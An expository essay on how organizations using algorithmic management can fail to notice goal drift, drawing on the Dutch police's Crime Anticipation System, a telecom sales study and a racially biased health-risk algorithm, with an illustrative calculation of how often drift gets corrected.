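# How organizations that decide by algorithm can lose sight of goal drift

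## What goal drift is and what it takes to notice it

Some call centres use voice-analysis software to judge whether agents express enough empathy on calls, as Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic management in a work context*. A company that buys such software presumably wants callers to feel that somebody listened to them, but the software can only score features of the agent's voice. Suppose that the score counts towards promotion, and that over some months agents learn which tones and phrases raise it. Scores would rise, but callers would be no better off, and perhaps worse off, because an agent who is busy sounding sorry has less attention for the caller's problem. The call centre would now be rewarding agents for sounding sympathetic, although nobody chose that as a goal.

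Scoring calls is part of a supervisor's job, so using software to do it is an example of algorithmic management, in which software, with or without AI, does all or part of managers' tasks such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. The intended goal is what the organization, or those entitled to set its aims, want to achieve, which here is for callers to feel well treated. The empathy score is a metric, a measured quantity that stands in for the intended goal. The working objective is what the system actually rewards or optimizes. Goal drift occurs when the gap between the intended goal and the working objective grows without anyone in authority having chosen it.

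Goal drift involves the whole arrangement of software, staff and incentives. In the call centre, the software may not have changed at all, but the agents changed how they worked in response to a fixed score. Jarrahi and colleagues stress that algorithms have no purpose of their own. People define their objectives, pick the data and decide whether to act on the output. An engineer who looks for drift only in the code may well find nothing wrong.

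It is debatable whether algorithmic management makes such a gap harder to notice and close. It may remove the people who would have noticed the gap, but it may also produce records that make the gap easier to find. Or people may notice as well as before but lose the power to object.

### How common the software is

Ordinary employers now use algorithmic management, which early research studied mostly on gig-work platforms such as Uber. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU agency Eurofound, reports that in a 2024 survey, 19% of employees in the EU said a computer program monitors their performance, 18% said one allocates their tasks and 10% said one determines their working hours. The practice is most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport. Clerical workers, technicians and machine operators report more of it than managers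 and professionals do, so the people best placed to change a system's objective often don't work under it themselves.

Employers report higher figures, partly because the questions are broader. In October 2026 the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. It found that 42% use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). A firm whose only such tool is a customer chatbot would count towards the 42%. Customer service was the most common use, at 47%, followed by monitoring performance and productivity (36%) and logistics, planning and staff scheduling (30%). The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives these as shares of the companies that use the tools, whereas EUbusiness gives the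 36% as a share of all companies interviewed. If The Brussels Times is right, only about 15% of the companies surveyed monitor performance this way.

In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automatic. 49% of companies do not trust such systems with decisions about staff. But a manager who has the last word can still keep approving recommendations that serve the wrong objective.

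Much of this software is not AI. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* counts 15 uses, from allocating schedules to keeping a performance leaderboard, and notes that the tools do not necessarily run on AI. It reports adoption ranging from 40% of firms in Japan to 90% in the United States, but acknowledges that such a broad definition raises the totals. A survey of workers by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) found that the most common forms of digital monitoring in the EU are the automatic recording of working hours and cards that track when people enter and leave. Neither needs machine learning. Goal drift doesn't need it either, since a simple rule with a reward attached is enough to produce it. The distinction still matters legally because, as Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating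 Table*, the EU's AI Act does not cover management tools that fall outside its definition of AI.

The overlap is also incomplete in the other direction. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that 30% of workers use AI at work, but drafting letters with a chatbot does not mean a clerk is managed by it.

### What does not count as goal drift

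Shops commonly use scheduling software that forecasts demand from seasonal patterns and past sales and sets shifts to match. If a new bypass takes traffic away from a shop, the forecasts will be too high until someone retrains the model on newer figures. This is called model drift. The model predicts less accurately because the world has changed, but its objective is as good as before.

Goal drift can happen even when every forecast is right. Suppose a retailer's head office wants customers to come back, but judges its shops on labour cost per forecast customer. The scheduling software cuts shifts, staff have no time to help customers, and some customers stop coming. The company retrains its forecasting model every month, so the model predicts the lower numbers quite accurately, and the software cuts shifts again. Someone who checked only the accuracy of the forecasts would conclude that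 the system was working well.

An organization may also change its goal deliberately, which is not drift. Suppose the directors of the call centre decide that short calls matter more to them than contented callers, and have the vendor rewrite the scoring. The agents may have a grievance, but somebody with authority chose the new objective. An agent sees that short calls now score better, but cannot tell from the score whether the directors ordered the change or a software update introduced it by accident. Identifying drift therefore requires knowing what the people in charge want, which they do not always make clear.

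Having a bad goal from the start is also not goal drift. If a delivery firm sets out to exploit its drivers and its software does so efficiently, there is no gap between the firm's goal and the software's objective. The problem is the goal itself, which needs a different remedy.

A case where the goal is sound but the objective is faulty from the first day is harder to classify. Amazon scrapped a recruiting engine that, Jarrahi and colleagues write, did not rank applicants for technical posts in a gender-neutral way. Amazon discovered that the algorithm was based on patterns in the résumés the company had received over ten years, in an industry where most workers were men. Presumably Amazon wanted the best applicants, but the engine favoured those who resembled earlier applicants. Strictly speaking, a gap that exists at launch and does not grow is a design error, not drift. People correct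 both in much the same way, but a good test before launch may catch a design error and cannot catch drift, which has not happened yet.

### The idea before computers

Organizations lost sight of their goals long before they used software to make decisions. In a 1940 essay reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) explains how this happens in a bureaucracy. An office needs its staff to behave reliably, so it instils devotion to the rules and rewards it with a secure, graded career. For safety, it instils more devotion than the work requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load. Officials then transfer their loyalty from the organization's aims to the details of the rules. Following the rules, originally a means, becomes an end in itself, which Merton calls the displacement of goals.

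The damage appears when officials correctly apply a rule to a case that its drafters did not foresee. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied to become an American citizen, and the law required five years of continuous residence. The US authorities held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone as a member of an American expedition, on a ship under the American flag.

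Merton adds that members of such a group seldom fully realize that the rule has failed unless they have first detached themselves from what it means to them. This claim is the part of the essay most relevant to noticing goal drift, but Merton illustrates it without measuring it, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

Merton's hypothesis applies only partly to software. It depends on feelings (loyalty, pride of craft, concern for a career) that a scheduling program doesn't have. The people who work with the program do have them, and can come to treat a good score as the job itself. A clerk treats a rule as absolute only after growing attached to it, whereas a program applies it that way from the first run unless somebody has written in exceptions.

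Two laws from the 1970s focus on measurement rather than sentiment. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more heavily decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls it as a throwaway line about central banks' monetary targets. When such pressure prevails, the result is metric capture, in which people and systems serve the metric at the expense of the goal it stood for.

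### Four steps to a correction

Neither law covers how an organization discovers that this has happened or what it does next. Drift ends only by luck unless someone sees the discrepancy, recognizes it as a fault in the objective, reports it, and reaches a person who can change the objective. These four steps are an analytic device, not a finding about how organizations behave. In practice they overlap, and the owner of a small shop may take all four in an afternoon.

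Seeing goal drift depends on managerial visibility, meaning what managers can learn about the work and how the system reaches its decisions. In the call centre, a supervisor might listen in and hear an agent apologize five times without fixing anything. An analyst might compare the empathy scores with the number of people who have to call again.

Recognizing goal drift is harder, because the same facts can have several explanations. If scores are high but repeat calls are rising, the product could have got worse, the new agents could need training, or the software could be mishearing certain accents. Only someone who considers that the score may reward the wrong thing will question the objective. Others will fix something else and may think they have solved the problem.

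A person who has understood the fault may still keep quiet about it. For example, a call center agent can say the phrases that the software rewards and then help the caller in the old way. This is a workaround, an informal departure from what the system prescribes or records, made to get work done or to avoid a penalty. Management doesn't learn about the fault from it. An override, by contrast, is a formal, recorded decision by a person to depart from an algorithm's recommendation, so others could follow it up. But each override settles only one case and doesn't change the algorithm's objective.

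To contest is to challenge a decision, or the objective behind it, before someone who can change it. Challenging a decision has a much narrower effect than challenging the objective. An agent who successfully appeals a low score gets a better one, but the scoring stays the same for everyone else. The person who can change the scoring may not work for the company, because, as Jarrahi and colleagues note, ordinary employers usually buy these systems from outside vendors.

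Amazon evidently completed all four steps with its recruiting engine, or it would not have scrapped it. Organizations could manage this less often than intuition suggests, as some invented numbers show. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a case of drift is corrected is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If a better dashboard then made every discrepancy visible, the chance would rise only to about 51%, because the other three steps could still fail.

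| Invented case | See | Recognize | Report | Reach | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dashboard | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 41% |
| Better data, recognition unchanged | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Better data, recognition halved | 100% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 26% |

The dashboard helps if nothing else changes. But if recognition also falls to 40%, the organization sees everything and corrects barely a quarter of it. An organization can therefore have more data and correct less. In this example, the dashboard is worth having for this purpose only if recognition stays above 64%.

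One possible reason recognition would fall just when the data improve is that a dashboard presents the work in terms of the metric. A manager who used to hear calls now sees scores, and a low score looks like the agent's fault. Merton quotes the line "A way of seeing is also a way of not seeing". But the arithmetic establishes only that recognition could fall. It could as easily rise if the dashboard also showed repeat calls and so prompted somebody to ask what the scores were worth.

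The assumption of independence matters too. If each step succeeds in 80% of cases, the share that gets through all four can range from 20%, if the failures all fall on different cases, to 80%, if they all fall on the same ones. Real organizations are unlikely to have fully separate steps. The supervisor who listens to calls is often also the person who knows what a good call sounds like and can walk down the corridor to tell someone. If the organization takes that supervisor off the calls, several of the percentages may drop together.

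## The view that delegation removes the people who would notice

By judging thousands of calls, a call centre supervisor learns to tell when an agent is apologizing without helping. She keeps that skill current by judging more calls as products and complaints change. When software takes over the scoring, she loses the practice. She may still recognize a bad call with a good score, but her successors, who have only worked with scores, may not.

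In its strongest form, the argument is that every metric leaves out part of the intended goal, and that someone who knows only the metric cannot see what is missing. People learn what is missing by doing the work, because much of that knowledge is never recorded in a manual or database. Delegating the work to software ends that practice. So the longer the software runs, the fewer people can tell that it is optimizing for the wrong objective.

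If this view is right, a trial will seldom reveal the problem. In the first year after a call centre installs software to judge calls, all its supervisors still know how to judge them without it. They catch the software's mistakes, and the company concludes that its supervision works. If a fifth of the remaining supervisors then leave each year, about a third of the original group is left after five years and about a tenth after ten. The company may still rely on its early conclusion, even though most of the supervisors it was based on have left.

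An older example comes from pulp mills. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) summarizes Zuboff's account of workers who judged pulp by its look and feel until information technology made them judge it at a distance, from symbols on a screen. A worker who handles the pulp can catch a faulty gauge, but someone who has only ever read the gauge probably can't, unless another instrument gives a different reading.

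### Fewer routines and less background knowledge

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, extend the argument from individuals to whole organizations. Organizations learn partly because their people do similar jobs in different ways. They argue that replacing those people's decisions with machine learning risks reducing both the variety of an organization's routines (its recurring ways of working) and the background knowledge that comes with a routine, such as why and in what circumstances it works.

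Suppose a retailer has ten shops and each manager draws up the rota. One manager schedules more staff on Saturdays than head office advises, and her customers come back more often. Head office can look into the difference between her shop and the others, and she can explain that people with complicated questions come in on Saturdays. If software then staffs all ten shops by the same formula, there is no longer a difference to look into, and after some years nobody is left who could have explained it.

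Balasubramanian and colleagues expect this to worsen what organization theorists call the myopia of learning, a tendency to learn from what is near and overlook what is distant. Losing repeat customers is a distant consequence, because it shows up long after the saving on wages.

Their article is theoretical and reports no data. Its argument is weakest where it links software with uniformity, because software can also vary its decisions. The retailer could have the software staff five randomly chosen shops generously and the other five sparingly. The retailer would learn more from that than from comparing ten managers' habits, because a manager who overstaffs Saturdays may also be better at her job in other ways. But somebody has to think of the experiment and decide which outcomes to compare, and a person who has worked a Saturday is more likely to suggest counting the customers who come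 back.

### The Crime Anticipation System

*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) reports 31 months of fieldwork on how knowledge shifted in the Dutch police as software arrived. The fieldwork ran from October 2016 to April 2019 and centred on the intelligence department of a police station in a large city. Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing its staff, attended 47 management meetings and, with her colleagues, drew on 33 formal interviews. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), an article she wrote with Huysman and Sergeeva, presents the same study.

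The police's own data scientists built the software, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), to predict where and when crimes such as burglary, car theft and robbery were most likely. According to Waardenburg and colleagues' earlier paper, the police hoped to schedule patrols more efficiently, to replace gut feeling with data and to prevent crimes instead of reacting to them. By 2018 nearly all of the country's 168 police stations used it.

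CAS divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, the data scientists took three years of records and set a reference date every two weeks, which gave 76 lines of data. Each line contained 47 predictive variables, of which 19 described the population, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households, and 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. The line also recorded whether the crime in question had happened before the next reference date.

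From these lines CAS learned by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. The method gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇))

Here the x's are a square's values on the 47 variables, and the b's are the weights (with b₀ a constant) that best fit the past records. Squares whose probability passed a threshold appeared in colour on a map, with darker colours for higher probabilities. The system updated itself every week.

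The working objective was thus to predict recorded crime, whereas the police wanted less crime. If residents of a district stopped reporting burglaries, the model would predict fewer there even if the actual number hadn't changed. Patrol officers' reporting habits also affect the records. The police acknowledge part of the problem in *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, where they note that an absence of reports does not always mean an area needs no extra policing. The system is also hard to check from its results, because if a patrol goes to a predicted square and deters the burglar, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm.

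Three groups dealt with CAS, and they rarely met. The data scientists worked in a different building and believed that they could and should generate their knowledge away from daily police work. The police managers, who decided where to send people, found the system complex and foreign. "You lost me at http," one told an intelligence officer. The intelligence officers were supposed to connect the other two groups. Until then they had mostly looked things up in police databases for others, a low-status back-office job that required no knowledge of technology or police work.

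### From messenger to curator

At first the intelligence officers only passed the predictions on, a role Waardenburg calls messenger. To produce the weekly overview the managers had requested, an officer selected a timeframe from a menu 168 times (six four-hour blocks a day, seven days a week, for four types of crime) and typed the predictions into a Word document. The officers didn't know what the predictions were based on, but one assumed the managers probably did. The data scientists thought the officers needed only the maps. The managers found the lists too long and tended to ignore them.

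The officers then tried to become interpreters, which meant learning about both the model and the police. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons behind each prediction, but received a list of the variables that didn't show which ones mattered for a particular square. They had more success when they took printed predictions to police officers and asked what was going on in the area, what locks the houses had and how good the street lighting was. They also searched the police databases for explanations.

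The intelligence officers found what looked like faults in CAS. People whose homes are burgled while they are out often know only that it happened between, say, 8:00 and 18:00. The officers concluded that CAS apparently counted such a burglary at the start of the period, which would explain why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. When they proposed a different calculation, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. Another officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in areas where cars were not allowed. The lead data scientist answered that it really was a parking area, which either of them could have checked by going there.

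Neither fault was goal drift. Counting burglaries at the wrong hour was a data-handling error that the police could have corrected without questioning the model's objective. But the intelligence officers saw a discrepancy, recognized a possible cause and reported it, as someone who had found drift would also have to do. They got no further because the people who could change the model did not accept their report.

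The officers had more freedom in what they told the managers. They cut the weekly overview from an average of 28 timeframes to five and from 56 locations to two, and added details about housing or possible suspects. They also deleted predictions that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions where there had been no burglaries the week before. The managers liked the result and invited the officers to their regular meetings. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award for it. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that the drop could have unrelated causes, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime. The algorithm's effect is even harder to isolate because the officers were already discarding most of its predictions.

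Finally the officers became what Waardenburg calls curators, and largely stopped using the predictions. Their head of department encouraged them to rely on their own expertise. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that stored and coded police reports and estimated when past crimes had happened from a weighted average of the reported periods. It had no learning algorithm and made no predictions. An officer would identify a problem from these data and perhaps check afterwards whether the CAS predictions matched. The head of department wanted to keep the choice of tools away from police management, which he said needed only a clear recommendation. The managers often looked at their phones during the presentations, generally followed the advice, and never noticed the change.

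The officers' substitution was a workaround rather than an override, because they hid it from the managers who acted on their advice. Hiding it also concealed that experienced users no longer trusted the predictions and that the station's decisions no longer depended much on them. Waardenburg and colleagues found that police officers' belief in the objectivity of algorithmic decisions grew while they followed recommendations that were largely subjective.

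The substitution also changed who set priorities. CAS could rank places and times for a given type of crime, but the intelligence officers now decided which problems deserved the managers' attention. On one slide, they recommended testing road users for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights. That may have been excellent advice, and the study gives no sign that the officers' priorities differed from those of the police. But if they had begun to differ, managers would have looked for the fault in the algorithm, which barely influenced the advice.

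The officers' judgement did not necessarily improve on the model's predictions. They considered their own crime times "more explainable", but that does not make them more accurate. Dropping a burglary prediction because the previous week was quiet also discards some cases where a model might add something to common sense. Waardenburg studied how the officers' role changed and did not test whether their advice prevented more crime than the predictions would have.

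The police managers fit the view that delegation removes the people who would notice. They had handed over the analysis, took no interest in how others did it, and could not tell when its basis changed. The intelligence officers do not fit it well. Working with CAS gave them a reason to learn about local crime, which their old job had never done, and they got better at spotting the system's mistakes with experience. But they could not change the model, and the data scientists who could knew little about police work.

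Waardenburg puts most of the blame on the opacity of machine learning, which she says created a boundary the officers could not cross. The method she describes makes this doubtful. In an ordinary logistic regression, each variable adds its weight times its value to the sum, so a program can list the largest contributions for any square. One intelligence officer said that even the top three variables would have helped. The list would not have revealed the causes of crime, because a variable can carry a large weight merely by standing in for another. But it might still have shown whether a square was red because of recent burglaries or because of the people who lived there. One officer wanted to know this to choose between sending a patrol and warning residents. If so, the police could have removed much of the obstacle by building the list and having the officers and data scientists meet more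 than twice a year.

### How the police gave up the system

The police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025. By then it had become simpler, having dropped the neighbourhood statistics from the national statistics office after 2022. Its entry in the Algorithm Register lists only two kinds of indicator: the number of incidents of a type of crime in or around a square over 12 weeks, and the number of known suspects of that crime living nearby. According to the entry, staff combined the results with other police information to recommend where to send people. That was the intended procedure, but the description would have given readers the wrong idea of how much the software contributed at the station Waardenburg studied.

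After the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly dropped CAS, a member of parliament asked the justice minister about it. The minister, Van Weel (2026), replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. About a year and a half earlier, the police had begun to professionalize their AI governance, including by continuously checking the legal, technical and ethical quality of their algorithms. They found that the criteria set for CAS no longer met current standards, and concluded that fixing the shortcomings was not worth the effort. The member of parliament had also asked whether CAS had lacked clear goals and measurable criteria for success. Van Weel did not answer directly, but said that the results of preventive measures are generally hard to measure.

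Hidden substitution would have made the effects of CAS harder to measure. Where intelligence officers replaced the predictions with their own recommendations, even a comparison of stations with and without CAS would have measured the officers' work along with the software's. Van Weel's letter does not mention substitution, so we can only guess that it contributed to the uncertainty. Towards the end of Waardenburg's fieldwork, however, intelligence officers from different stations were agreeing at their meetings that they needed to replace the predictions, so the practice may have been fairly common.

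The review that ended CAS was part of a central procedure, and the minister's account gives no role to knowledge gained on the street. This counts against the claim that only people close to the work can stop a system that has drifted from its goal. But the police had used CAS for ten years by then, and users at one station had stopped relying on it by 2019. If the police had had a way to hear from those users, they could have asked at least six years earlier how useful CAS was.

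### The sales staff who pretended

In the police study, the people who hid their disbelief gained influence, but sales staff who did something similar at a telecommunications company lost out. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company's sales organization introduced an algorithmic technology to predict what customers would do. Its account managers had relied on personal contact and long relationships to understand their customers, while the data scientists proposed to use large datasets.

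The account managers disliked the change but did not fight it openly. They pretended to go along with it while avoiding any real change in how they worked, which Pachidi and colleagues call symbolic conformity. The technologists meanwhile emphasized the technology's benefits, and could cite the sales staff's apparent cooperation as evidence. People took the pretence as a sign of success. This strengthened the case for going further, which led the account managers to pretend more. The company eventually implemented the change in full, and a model's predictions replaced knowledge of customers as what counted in sales.

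An invented example shows how such a pretence can mislead. An account manager receives a list of 100 customers who the model predicts will buy. She ignores it, calls 20 people she knows are ready to buy, and sells to 12 of them. To avoid an argument, she reports that she worked from the list. The company credits the list with the 12 sales and concludes that it needs the list more than it needs her. It cannot discover its mistake until she has left, and by then nobody may remember how she chose whom to call.

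An earlier account of the telecom case differs in one respect. As Waardenburg and colleagues summarize it, the account managers refused to engage with the analytics at all, the conflict escalated, and the company laid some of them off. The accounts are compatible if the account managers avoided the models in their daily work while appearing cooperative to the technologists. When staff refuse openly, managers can tell that experienced people see a problem, even if managers attribute the refusal to self-interest, but they lose that warning when staff pretend to cooperate.

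The telecom case is closer than the police case to what the view predicts, because the company stopped relying on the practice through which its staff had come to know customers. Besides fading through disuse, the account managers' knowledge came to look unnecessary partly because of what they themselves did while they still had it, a cause that the view tends to leave out.

The cases may have differed because of what each group claimed to be doing. Intelligence officers said they made CAS useful, so any success attributed to CAS was also a reason to keep them. The data scientists at the telecom company claimed that prediction could work without personal relationships, which meant the company had more reason to do without account managers whenever a success was credited to the models. This is speculation based on only two cases, and the organizations differed in many other ways.

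### Whether the knowledge is lost or moves elsewhere

Both studies were published partly because they were surprising. Waardenburg became interested in the intelligence officers when she was surprised to see that police managers did not use CAS themselves, and Pachidi and colleagues describe their outcome as surprising. A company where supervisors understood the software, complained about a bad objective and had it changed would make a less interesting article. So the two cases show how delegation can hide what a system is doing, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

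Neither study measures whether a goal drifted. That would take a statement of what the organization wanted at the start, a record of what the system rewarded over the years, and a way to compare the two. The telecom company's customers may have been served worse, or the models may have found needs that the account managers had missed. The police managers might have endorsed all of the intelligence officers' priorities if asked. The researchers observed that managers could see less, which would make drift harder to find if it occurred.

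The organization of the police could also explain much of what happened. Waardenburg calls it hierarchical and siloed, and suggests studying workplaces where developers and users cooperate more closely. She also expects professions to differ. Radiologists, for example, may demand evidence that police managers did not want. A police manager who never asks how an assistant arrives at a recommendation would understand it no better if the assistant used paper maps. In that case the problem is delegating without asking questions, and software matters mainly because it makes the questions seem too technical to ask.

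In other occupations, delegation often seems to redistribute knowledge. Waardenburg and colleagues cite Nelson and Irwin's research on librarians, who responded to the spread of internet search by becoming experts in interpreting results and teaching others to search, and Barrett and colleagues' study of a pharmacy robot. Technicians learned to repair the robot and pharmacists had more time for clinical research, while assistants lost many of their tasks and some of their expertise. If a robot's objective were wrong in a way that only an assistant would notice, the pharmacy would be worse off even though its staff as a whole had learned a great deal.

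The view therefore depends on which knowledge disappears and on whether the people who still have it can reach someone able to change the system. Neither ethnography tests its central prediction, that an organization becomes less able to notice goal drift the longer it delegates. Experiments on skill loss can show whether individuals get worse at a task they have stopped doing, but the prediction concerns organizations over many years. Researchers could test it by finding firms that handed the same task to software at different times, giving their staff a copy of the system with a deliberately faulty objective, and seeing who finds the fault. If the prediction is right, the firms that delegated earliest should do worst, except where staff still do some of the work by hand.

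## The view that algorithms make drift easier to find

A supervisor who judges calls by ear can drift too. Suppose that long calls keep other callers waiting, that she receives the complaints about waiting, and that over two years she comes to mark long calls down. Agents learn to hurry, though nobody in authority decided that short calls matter more than satisfied callers. If an agent asks about a low mark, she will sincerely tell him that he sounded impatient. Her notes contain only the marks, so nobody can check whether that was the reason.

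If a company scores calls with software instead of a supervisor, it can check whether the scoring has drifted from its goal. Someone had to specify what the software should score, and the company can store each score with its call and run last year's version on this year's calls. Drift may be easier to find in the software even if it judges calls less well than the supervisor did.

In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska makes part of this case in a reply to Dariusz Jemielniak, who argues that AI stops organizations from questioning their own premises. She answers that organizations run by people have long had the same failing. In 1978, Argyris and Schön described how organizations respond to errors by adjusting their behaviour without changing their norms. Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster traced how routines kept people from recognizing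 that something was going wrong. Przegalinska considers it an empirical question whether people and software together do better than people alone, and calls the evidence mixed. Her examples lower the standard that software has to meet but don't show that software meets it.

### What an investigator can do with software

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make the positive argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, where they apply it to discrimination law. A court that wants to know why a firm hired so few women must question people who may lie, or who may not know the answer because people often construct their reasons after they have chosen. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can read an algorithm's code and tell what it will do. But an investigator can examine what its builders put into it and experiment with it.

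The argument depends on separating two algorithms. The "trainer" takes past data and an objective and produces the "screener", which scores each applicant. Suppose a company wants good salespeople and gives the trainer the objective of finding applicants likely to bring in the most revenue in their first year. An investigator can read that objective and ask whether it is sensible, since a salesperson can also raise first-year revenue by promising customers things the product can't do. If a human sales director did the hiring, she would have to guess his objective from the people he hired. She can also delete a two-year career break from a rejected applicant's file and run the screener again. If the score jumps, she knows that the break was lowering it, and she could not reliably learn this about the director's decisions by interviewing him.

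When two groups fare differently, Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that investigators determine whether the cause is the objective, the available data, a screener that optimizes badly, or differences that arose before anyone applied. A company could examine disappointing results in the same way, which would help it recognize drift. If its new salespeople sell a lot but customers leave, the objective is at fault. If they sell less than the screener predicted, the model may be out of date.

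All this requires the company to have kept the training data, the objective and the screener. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules making companies keep them, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Even with all three, an investigator might not notice that call centre agents had learned to game the score.

### The health-risk algorithm

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so commercial software helps choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

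The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of this score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The stated aim was to find people with complex health needs, but the software ranked patients by predicted spending.

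The score was fair as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients' care $4,995. The researchers then compared the score with a second measure, the number of chronic conditions in each patient's medical record. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Their care cost on average $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as poverty and mistrust that keep people from getting care. Because the software correctly predicted this lower spending, it gave Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients.

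The test amounts to checking an equation:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Here R is the score, H is the patient's health and E is the average, so the equation holds if Black and White patients with the same score are equally sick on average. It failed for health but roughly held when H was replaced with cost.

A company could adapt the test to look for drift by comparing two periods instead of two groups. Suppose that among callers whose agents scored 80, 10% had to ring again in January and 20% in December. A score of 80 would then no longer mean what it did. This would give the company a place to start, but it would still have to investigate, because a worse product could also lead to more repeat calls.

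Changing the target changed which patients the software flagged. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when a model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A better-known figure, that the Black share of automatically identified patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. That figure measures the size of the gap and does not predict what a new target would achieve.

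The doctors saw the patients but had corrected little of this. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made it 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters that the data don't cover, so the doctors may have noticed more than they could act on. But even a doctor who knows her own patients well can't see that, across thousands of others, the same score goes with different degrees of illness.

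Experts with more data had not reported the gap either. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, but judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. An evaluation that tests software against its own objective can't show that the objective is wrong, however much data it uses.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% by one measure, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the figure as 84%. Chicago Booth does not report whether the manufacturer changed the product hospitals use.

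Later researchers have used the case to test automated methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a tool that identified the biased target from the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. The search therefore needs fewer records, but the tool chose among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and a person had to include chronic conditions as an option.

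The hospital's problem was probably a design error rather than goal drift, because nothing suggests that the software ever predicted anything but costs. The size of the gap between the working objective and the goal is also debatable, since these programmes exist partly to save money. A hospital that cared only about savings could have called the software a success. The researchers could identify a fault because the manufacturer had stated an aim that concerned health.

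### How much people must keep adjusting

Finding a bad target is only useful if the organization can then learn a better one. In *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues (2021) used agent-based simulations to examine when machine-learning systems help an organization learn. The simulations contained simplified people and systems that learned according to fixed rules. The researchers varied how well a system could learn at the outset, how much people adjusted it afterwards, and whether people mostly explored new ideas or exploited what they already knew. The table shows what happened as people adjusted the systems more.

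| System at the outset | People mostly exploit | People mostly explore |
|---|---|---|
| Learns poorly | Helps, but by less and less | Helps, and by more and more |
| Learns well | Effect weakens | Helps up to a point, then less |

*Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023), a dissertation that reprints these findings, concludes that an organization needs at least moderate adjustment to reach a high level of knowledge. The organization also cannot leave the adjusting to the IT department, because the work requires people who understand the problem in depth. The Dutch police did roughly the opposite with their crime prediction system, whose data scientists rejected the intelligence officers' corrections.

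In simulations, Sturm and colleagues found that relying on machine learning can help organizations in fast-changing environments if people keep exploring and the organization invests heavily in setting up the system and quickly builds in the beliefs of its most knowledgeable people. A system that learned well from the start also reduced the need for people to explore in these simulations, whereas Balasubramanian and colleagues expect machine learning to make organizations more short-sighted.

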